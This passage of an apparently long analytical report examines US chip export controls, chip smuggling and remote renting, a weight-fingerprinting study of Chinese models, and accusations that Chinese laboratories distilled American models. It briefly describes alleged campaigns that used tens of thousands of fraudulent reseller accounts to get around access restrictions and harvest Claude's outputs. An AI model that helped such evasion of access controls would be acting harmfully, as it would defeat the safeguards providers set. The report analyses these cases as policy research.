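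RAND argued that an earlier ban would have forced DeepSeek to use H20s and made V3 much harder to train. V3's main training run took about 54 days. By a rough calculation, it would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s, which are each 6.7 times slower, and DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 of them to finish in the same time. SemiAnalysis thought the company had access to or had ordered more than twice that many.

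High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s also predated the controls. If those chips had run at a third of their peak speed, as V3's H800s did, they could have performed the same number of operations as V3's training run in a little over five weeks. Training on them would have been harder in practice, since A100s cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and High-Flyer needed some of them for trading. But even a flawless rule in October 2022 would not have made it impossible to train a model like V3.

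### Four readings from early 2025

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Brookings reasoned that engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers could not solve problems by adding hardware. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Brookings recommended domestic investment and regulation friendly to innovation. It also disclosed unrestricted donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which would benefit from light regulation. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the milder claim that limits on computing power had "likely catalysed some of these innovations".

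RAND and CSIS both replied that every leading laboratory was already trying to save computing power. RAND added that if scarcity were an advantage, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. CSIS pointed out that High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls, because its trading programs competed on speed.

DeepSeek's methods support both sides. DeepSeek developed the schedule that hides slow communication between servers in direct response to the H800, so the controls seem to have caused that innovation. But it mostly recovered performance that an H100 would have provided. Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic save computation on any suitable hardware, and American laboratories had the same reason to use them. The Brookings argument holds only if scarcity produced general methods like these sooner than they would otherwise have appeared.

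CSIS also argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so any chip it sold to China would have been one fewer for its other customers, most of them American. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take their money. On this view, the controls could help American laboratories even if they did not slow Chinese ones.

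CSIS cited Liang's complaint about chip bans as evidence that the controls already hurt, along with DeepSeek's decision to stop accepting new users when demand surged after R1. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a chip shortage was far more likely. CSIS's third piece of evidence, Liang's estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same result, is weaker. CSIS attributed this gap to the H800, but in his July 2024 interview Liang attributed a similar one to weaker training methods and less efficient use of data.

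Amodei took the strongest position, that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the decisive systems to need in 2026 or 2027. He reasoned that a country could hide a $1 billion trade but would struggle to hide a $10 billion one. He saw DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since a company that could evade them freely would own only H100s. His company competes with DeepSeek for customers and would benefit if DeepSeek had fewer chips, although he denied that controls were a way to avoid competition.

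Amodei and CSIS agreed about policy but disagreed about how much the controls had affected DeepSeek. Amodei thought that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American laboratories and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. CSIS considered chip restrictions the company's greatest challenge. If Amodei was right, the controls had achieved little by January 2025, and the case for them depended almost entirely on their future effects.

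### Estimating the effect of the controls

To measure what the controls did, one would have to compare China with a China that had never faced them:

effect on the lag = lag with controls − lag without controls.

Only DeepSeek's actual lag is observable, not the lag it would have had without export controls. R1 was 4.3 months behind by Epoch AI's rule. If DeepSeek would have been two months behind with unlimited chips, the controls added 2.3 months. If plentiful chips would have made its engineers wasteful and left it six months behind, the controls shortened the lag by 1.7 months. R1's lag is consistent with both possibilities, so DeepSeek can have succeeded in staying close and still have been held back by the controls. CSIS thought it entirely possible that China would already have been ahead without controls, because before 2022 its leading companies were spending nearly as much on data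 centres as American ones.

If scarcity drives efficiency, Chinese research should have shifted towards efficient methods after October 2022, and more than research elsewhere. Jin and colleagues found that China's relative emphasis did shift towards subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. They also measured how often programmers copied the code of language-model projects to modify it. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones.

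Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an association, and the timing makes it hard to interpret. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first chip controls and gave Chinese developers a separate reason to take up language models. Cheap, efficient models also appeal to companies that have no trouble getting chips. Even if the controls caused the whole shift, that would show only that researchers changed direction, not that they made more progress than they would have with better hardware.

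Smuggling is clearer evidence that Chinese buyers valued the banned chips. According to CSIS, there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell the H800, but large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024, soon after the 2023 rule banned that chip. Buyers do not usually take legal risks for chips they can easily do without, so the 2023 rule constrained them more than the 2022 rule had, even though some banned chips still reached China.

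The argument from delay makes a prediction about later years. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that the computing power used in AI grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together multiply a leader's effective computing power by 13.8. A follower that can buy no more chips gains only the factor of three. The leader passes through a threefold gain in about five months, so each year with a frozen supply would add

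12 × (1 − ln 3 / ln 13.8) ≈ 7 months

to the follower's lag. Starting from R1's 4.3 months, DeepSeek would have been about 13 months behind when it released V4 Pro in April 2026. The actual lag was 8.5 months, and Kimi K3 reduced China's lag to 5.3 months that July. Perhaps leaders' computing power had stopped growing so quickly, or copying made up for missing hardware. But the calculation also assumes that Chinese laboratories got no new chips, and that assumption was false.

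### Huawei's chips in training and in use

The most obvious lawful substitute is the Ascend, a line of AI chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. CSIS reported that by early 2025 DeepSeek had tested the Ascend 910C and found it unattractive for training. The chip delivered about 60% of an H100's performance for inference, which means running a finished model for users. DeepSeek thought Huawei's software would take years to become a workable alternative to Nvidia's.

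The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and continued to use Huawei's for inference. A 2025 technical paper had already shown that R1 could run well on Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Ascend chips.

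Training is harder than inference on weak hardware because thousands of chips must exchange results for weeks without errors. Inference needs far fewer chips for each copy of a model, and a faulty chip affects only some users. Huawei's Ascend chips can still help with research indirectly. A laboratory that serves its customers on Ascends can save its Nvidia chips for training. Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of inference, because the model attempts each problem many times.

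China's supply of these chips depended heavily on a failure to enforce export controls. Huawei used shell companies to order parts from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than two million Ascend processor dies this way. Each 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during assembly, so two million dies would yield 750,000 working chips. For inference, those would be equivalent to about 450,000 H100s, more than twice as many as xAI had in its largest cluster in early 2025. RAND gave a lower estimate of at least hundreds of thousands of dies.

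The chips also need high-bandwidth memory. News of an American plan to stop its sale to China leaked in the summer of 2024, but the ban did not come until December. Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply, mostly from Samsung, according to CSIS's industry sources.

Domestic production was much more limited. CSIS estimated that SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, got only 16 fully functional Ascend dies from each silicon wafer, which has room for about 80. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic, telling Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

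### Smuggled and rented chips

Journalists at The Information spoke to people in eight smuggling networks in 2024, each of which had apparently completed deals worth more than $100 million. CSIS reports that when smugglers learned of an inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. The agency responsible for catching them had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to oversee all American dual-use exports.

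Renting was simpler, because a Chinese laboratory could use someone else's chips over the internet, such as those in a Malaysian data centre. This remained possible although companies headquartered in China had needed a licence since November 2023 to obtain advanced chips, even for a subsidiary abroad. Lawyers were unsure whether the licence requirement still applied after Washington abandoned a broader set of rules in 2025, but CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the government confirmed it on 31 May 2026. The May guidance also allowed legitimate data centres to keep using their existing chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

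The two routes could overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that it is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

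### Traces of Blackwell chips in published weights

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 technical study by Will DePue, examined the weights that Chinese laboratories had published for signs of the chips used to produce them. The evidence it provided did not depend on smugglers or anonymous officials.

Before training, software sets a model's weights to random numbers. These come from a formula that always gives the same sequence for the same starting value, or seed. A chip's processor cores generate the numbers together, so their arrangement depends on how many cores the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips for AI training have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of the original numbers. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of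 seeds and arrangements for those that best matched this trace.

With so many combinations tried, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. The six models that appeared to come from Blackwell chips had matches of 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

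| Laboratory | Last model with a Hopper trace | First model with a Blackwell trace | Estimated Blackwell chips for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4 Flash, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

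The trace identifies only the chip that created the initial numbers. A laboratory could start a model on one chip and train it on another, though it would have little reason to. The estimates of cluster size are based on each model's size and training data and have wide margins, from 1,000 to 8,000 chips for K3. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. V3's trace is also consistent with DeepSeek's account, but it can't distinguish an H800 from an H100.

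The study cannot show where the chips were, how the laboratories got access to them or whether anyone broke the law, because a Blackwell chip in a rented Malaysian data centre leaves the same trace as one smuggled into China. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Amodei had doubted that China could hide purchases of $10 billion or more, but Chinese companies could also get access to chips by renting abroad, which did not require hiding.

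The study also allows a rough comparison of laboratories before and after they gained access to better chips. Moonshot's lag fell from 7.6 months with K2.5 to 5.3 with K3, while DeepSeek's rose from 4.3 months with R1 to 8.5 with V4 Pro, which also has a Blackwell trace. The newest readable models from Alibaba and Zhipu still had Hopper traces, yet CAISI estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind. Better chips help, but in these few cases other differences between the laboratories mattered at least as much.

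Training may not require Nvidia chips either. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on other specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia chips in the model's weights.

### The squeeze of autumn 2026

The Commerce Department moved to restrict renting four days after DePue's study appeared. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that work as one unit count together towards this threshold. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

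The threshold equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s or about 210 B300s. V3's 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the threshold, and a cluster of the size estimated for K3 would be several times the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small experiments, but not for a large training run unless the supplier has a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

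At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic became better at detecting and blocking distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, describes the effects, citing people familiar with the matter. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to the barriers against distillation and said the new chip rule could postpone the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

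Moonshot usually needs six months between major releases and expected this to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that their lag, then three to six months, could reach nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

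These are mostly forecasts by companies or their employees, and Reuters published them a week after the rule took effect. A developer that misses a deadline may also prefer to blame Washington rather than its own engineering. Z.AI's delay began before the rule, so the rule cannot explain all of it, although the company may have lost suppliers who saw the rule coming. The market for rented chips did react quickly. According to The Business Times, the hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

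In Gan's model, a longer lag could have several causes, and the lag alone would not be enough to identify them. In the earlier example, the follower settled six months behind. If the lag grew to nine months, the follower's own research could have slowed from 0.4 to 0.1 units a month for lack of chips. Equally, copying could have closed only 6.7% of the gap each month instead of 10%. Part of an increase might also come from faster American progress, since the same follower would go from six months behind to eight if the leader doubled its speed.

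Each restriction probably also increases the other's effect. A laboratory that trains on a stronger model's answers needs less computation, because it does not have to find good solutions by trial and error. If it loses access to those answers, it needs more chips, and if it loses chips, the answers become more valuable. The two restrictions together could then cause a longer delay than the sum of the delays each would cause alone, in which case there would be no correct way to divide the delay between chips and distillation.

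A fair comparison requires laboratories affected by only one of the restrictions. The overseas rule would have little effect on a company with enough chips of its own, so a delay at that company would suggest that the restriction on distillation was the cause. A delay at a company that rented its chips abroad but had never relied on American models' answers would reflect the effect of the overseas rule. That effect will still be hard to see before the 90-day period ends, because laboratories can keep training on the chips they already rent.

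## Copying a leading model: experiments and traces

A laboratory can follow a leader in four ways. It can read published methods, build on an open-weight model, train on a rival's outputs (distillation), or steal the rival's weights.

DeepSeek used published methods. The reinforcement learning method behind R1 simplifies proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a comparison in which the older method did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning, so DeepSeek's version mainly saved computation and effort. Reading published research was not enough, though, because DeepSeek's researchers tried two other published ideas and could not make either work well at scale: rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching systematically through possible continuations, as programs that play Go do.

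Other companies' open weights mattered less, because DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch and built R1 on V3. It used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama only as starting points for its six small distilled models.

The serious dispute about DeepSeek is over distillation. The accusations against it do not include the theft of weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls the nearest case to weight theft, in which the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such secrets can save a follower many experiments, but they are not a finished model.

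### What imitation achieved in 2023

In early 2023, many people in the industry believed that anyone could copy ChatGPT cheaply by training an open model on its answers. Sernau's memo relied partly on such models, including Koala, which had done well when people compared its answers with ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these models had acquired ChatGPT's abilities or only its style. Seven of the eight researchers on the paper had also developed Koala.

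"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) tested models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On tests with checkable answers in general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitators were no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. More training data did not help. When asked a technical question about machine learning, one imitator produced the same kind of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, in the same confident tone, but its answer was completely wrong, which a crowd worker without expert knowledge could easily miss.

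Imitation worked much better for a narrow skill. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in one test of factual knowledge, and a model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Results also improved steadily with larger base models, which have learned from vast amounts of text but have not yet had any specialised training. The researchers pointed out that their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a base model's training text, so it could hardly supply the same knowledge. They advised open-model developers to build better base models instead of relying on imitation.

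### A controlled comparison with R1 as the teacher

The R1 paper contains a more favourable test of distillation. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. It trained one version on about 800,000 samples produced with R1, and another by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table also includes QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model of the same size.

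| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning alone | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 72.6% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 94.3% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 62.1% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 57.2% | 40.2% | 41.9% |

On the contest, the distilled model scored within about seven points of R1's 79.8%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model finds itself, and a small model rarely solves hard problems. The much larger R1 had already solved many of them, and DeepSeek discarded R1's wrong answers before training the smaller model on the rest.

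The distillation step was also very cheap. The full set has 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 680 H800 hours, or roughly $1,350 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Producing the samples took another 5,000 hours. By comparison, training R1 and R1-Zero took about 142,000 hours, and training V3 took almost 2.8 million. These figures show how much a follower saves when someone else has paid to train the teacher model, but they offer little guidance on how to train one.

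These results fit the 2023 findings better than they first appear to. DeepSeek used about 29 times as many tokens as the largest imitation set that Gudibande and colleagues tried. Three quarters of its samples were in mathematics and programming, so the training was closer to teaching a narrow skill than to copying a whole model. The samples also included the reasoning, while the ChatGPT conversations usually contained only finished answers.

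The base model still made a large difference. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of four sizes on the same samples. From the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), they scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on the contest. Even the smallest did far better than GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. But its lead did not extend to the science questions, where it scored 34% and GPT-4o scored 50%, or to the programming problems, where it scored 17% and GPT-4o scored 33%.

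Other researchers soon found that a strong base model may need very few examples. Early in 2025, they made s1 by training another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. This roughly doubled the Qwen model's score on the same contest. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so it must have known most of it already and learned from the examples to apply that knowledge in long, careful solutions.

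A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had tried something similar by November 2024, two months before R1. The team selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

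### The suspicion that R1 copied o1

OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Amodei, whose company competes with both, told ChinaTalk shortly afterwards that he had not looked closely at the evidence and could not say whether the claim was true. He thought investigators could look for distillation by comparing many outputs from the two models, because a distilled model tends to have its teacher's mannerisms, and he hoped somebody would turn this into a proper statistical test.

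Such a test could not easily show intent. By 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on ordinary web pages would pick up some of its habits. DeepSeek gave this explanation in the revised R1 paper, saying it had trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, some of which contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model might have learned from these answers indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not included them intentionally. For later stages, the paper describes examples that came from DeepSeek's own models. R1-Zero wrote the first samples of reasoning, which V3 and human annotators then revised.

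Outsiders cannot check this account because DeepSeek has not published the text it trained V3 on. But the company did test whether its training method worked only on models trained on o1's reasoning. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI first showed o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the problems in the 2024 contest, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. On the 2025 contest, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

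The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to reason this way without examples from o1, but it cannot rule out that OpenAI's answers also helped V3. The effect was also much smaller than in R1. According to the paper, DeepSeek's early attempts with other small models failed because the models began to repeat themselves instead of using longer reasoning.

There was also less to copy from o1 than from most models. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, so anyone who bought o1's answers got the solutions without most of the steps behind them. Amodei connected this precaution with the threat of distillation. DeepSeek's R1 displayed its reasoning, which made it easier to copy than o1, the model that people accused DeepSeek of copying. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* calls displaying the reasoning unusual for the time.

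R1 also did well on problems that were new to it. On the 2025 contest, held after R1 was trained, it solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 could not have done this by memorising answers, but it could have by learning general methods from o1's solutions, so the result is evidence against only the crudest kind of copying.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies made more detailed accusations in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Just Security also says Google had documented similar attempts against Gemini. Mahmood, who testified before the same committee in April, quoted OpenAI as calling the methods "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

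Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | What they were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
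| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools and computers, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The laboratories allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment patterns and other data attached to the requests, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. While Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign, it released a new model, and MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

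These details make the accusation more credible than OpenAI's original one, although Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it competes with all three laboratories and supports chip controls. The main weakness for the argument about R1 is that Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so readers can't tell whether the exchanges took place before January 2025.

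DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but even a small number can be useful, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and these grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. To train the program that scored R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 judge each pair four times, for at least 264,000 judgements in total. A laboratory with 150,000 exchanges could replace more than half of those judgements with ones from a stronger model.

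Anthropic argued that distillation explains much of the apparent failure of chip controls, and that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. But training a model the size of V3 on 800,000 samples would take about 780 H800 hours per pass, which is within reach of almost any laboratory. Training the base model took V3's developers more than 3,000 times as many hours. Chip controls can therefore limit what a copier gains, by limiting the quality of its base model, but they can hardly prevent the copying. Reinforcement learning on tasks taken from a stronger model does need more computing power.

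The US government took up the companies' complaints in April. A White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. In statements reported by Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he defended using distillation to make smaller models and condemned only covert, large-scale distillation.

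The accusation about K3 has a timing problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most six and a half weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. MiniMax allegedly changed its target within a day, which suggests that this is enough time for the last stages of training. But K3's base model must have been largely or entirely finished when Fable 5 came out.

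On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the extraction, and they called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory lists the models each company targeted and the ways it disguised its requests.

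*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies also claimed distillation had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. Buying the answers would not have changed that figure much. At o1's price in January 2025, a billion output tokens cost $60,000, so even ten billion would have cost $600,000, about a tenth of V3's reported cost. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the value of the research behind the answers. That value could be very large, but DeepSeek had never included even its own earlier research in the figure.

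China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that because Chinese laboratories had less computing power, they had found ways to cut the calculations in a model's attention mechanism by a factor of about ten. His explanation and the accusations can both be true, since a laboratory that distils a rival's answers still has to design its own model.

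For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for teams of AI agents to train a small model to organise the agents' work. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters' questions.

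The researchers described these projects themselves, so there is little doubt that they happened. The projects also appear much more ordinary than the campaigns Anthropic described. Distillation is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. According to AsiaOne, American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

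### Why copying may fail on long tasks

A model that imitates another well on short questions may still do badly on long tasks. Suppose that a task takes *T* steps and that at each step the student has a probability *ε* of doing something its teacher would not have done. If the steps are independent, the chance that the student leaves the teacher's path at some point is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*.

If a student model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over ten steps it is less than 10%. To bring the risk over 100 steps down to 10%, the student would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.1%.

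This arithmetic applies to any model that makes mistakes, including one that learned without a teacher. Imitators have an additional problem because their training examples come from situations the teacher reached, and a good teacher seldom gets into the kind of trouble a weaker student does. After its first mistake, the student may be in a situation for which it has no examples, which makes another mistake more likely.

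The calculation assumes that a student never recovers from a wrong token, but reasoning models often do. R1 solved 61.8% of 366 mathematics competition problems, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on each. If every wrong token had led to a wrong answer, R1 would have needed an error rate of about one in 18,000 to score that well. R1 more likely made mistakes and corrected them, as the frequent use of "wait" in its reasoning suggests. Training on such samples gives a student examples of recovery as well.

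Even a modest ability to recover changes the result. If a student that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on the path at each step, the probability that it is off the path after a long time settles at

*ε* / (*ε* + *r*) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%,

where *r* is the chance of recovery. That is much lower than the 63% chance of having left the path at least once. The student can also reach the goal by a different route from the teacher's, and some mistakes do no harm. Real errors are not independent either. They tend to cluster around a few difficult decisions.

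A developer can also avoid the problem by training the student on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning does this, and so does having a teacher grade the student's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way. If this is true, an argument based on imitating a teacher's answers would not apply to that part of DeepSeek's training.

The evidence from Chinese models is mixed. Kimi K3 completed far fewer steps than American models in simulated hacking, which fits the argument. But The Decoder suggests a simpler explanation, that a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples to learn from because Anthropic's safeguards normally block advanced requests of this kind. The testers had switched those safeguards off. K3 also scored higher than Fable 5 on the long practical tasks that Cloutier and colleagues devised, which would be surprising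 if imitation always broke down over many steps. If K3 was copied from Claude, it seems to have been weak mainly on the kinds of requests that Claude normally would not answer.

### How much of the lag copying explains

Copying explains R1's timing better than it explains how DeepSeek built the model. When OpenAI demonstrated o1 in September 2024, every laboratory learned that long reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning, worked. DeepSeek could then concentrate on that approach without knowing OpenAI's recipe, and its failed attempts with other methods suggest that it didn't know the recipe. A laboratory can follow a leader this way without access to the leader's model, and terms of service cannot prevent it.

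The engineering that made V3 cheap could not have come from another model's answers, which contain no information about how to route tokens between experts or hide the delay between servers. DeepSeek's own work, together with published research, therefore accounts for most of V3's efficiency. It probably also accounts for most of R1's reasoning, since the method worked on a base model older than o1. OpenAI's outputs may have improved V3 and R1, whether DeepSeek collected them deliberately or found them on the web, but neither the experiments nor the accusations show that R1 depended on them.

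Distillation probably mattered more by 2026. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated that their lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine without it. In Gan's model, the lag is inversely proportional to the rate of copying, *δ*. Distillation would therefore account for a third of that rate if the lag grew from six months to nine, and two thirds if it grew from three to nine, assuming that DeepSeek's own research continued at the same speed. The inputs are second-hand guesses, but they came from people with little reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models.

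A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If DeepSeek's reported estimate is right, the official could be correct about DeepSeek in 2026, but the evidence for January 2025 favours the view that distillation was only one factor.

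## Share prices, usage and revenue after the releases

The first laboratory to reach a new capability has to recover its research costs from customers. A follower that matches it a few months later, by copying or by its own work, can compete for those customers before the leader has earned its money back. Share prices give an early indication of how much investors expected this competition to matter. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, published in October 2026, Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy compares share price movements after R1 and after Kimi K3.

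### Two sell-offs

Taboga chose a short window for each release and measured the change in closing price from the first day to the last. The R1 window, 24–27 January 2025, ran from a Friday to a Monday, so the figures cover a single day's trading. That day came a week after the release, because prices moved only after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. The K3 window, 15–17 July 2026, covers two days of trading around the announcement.

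| | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
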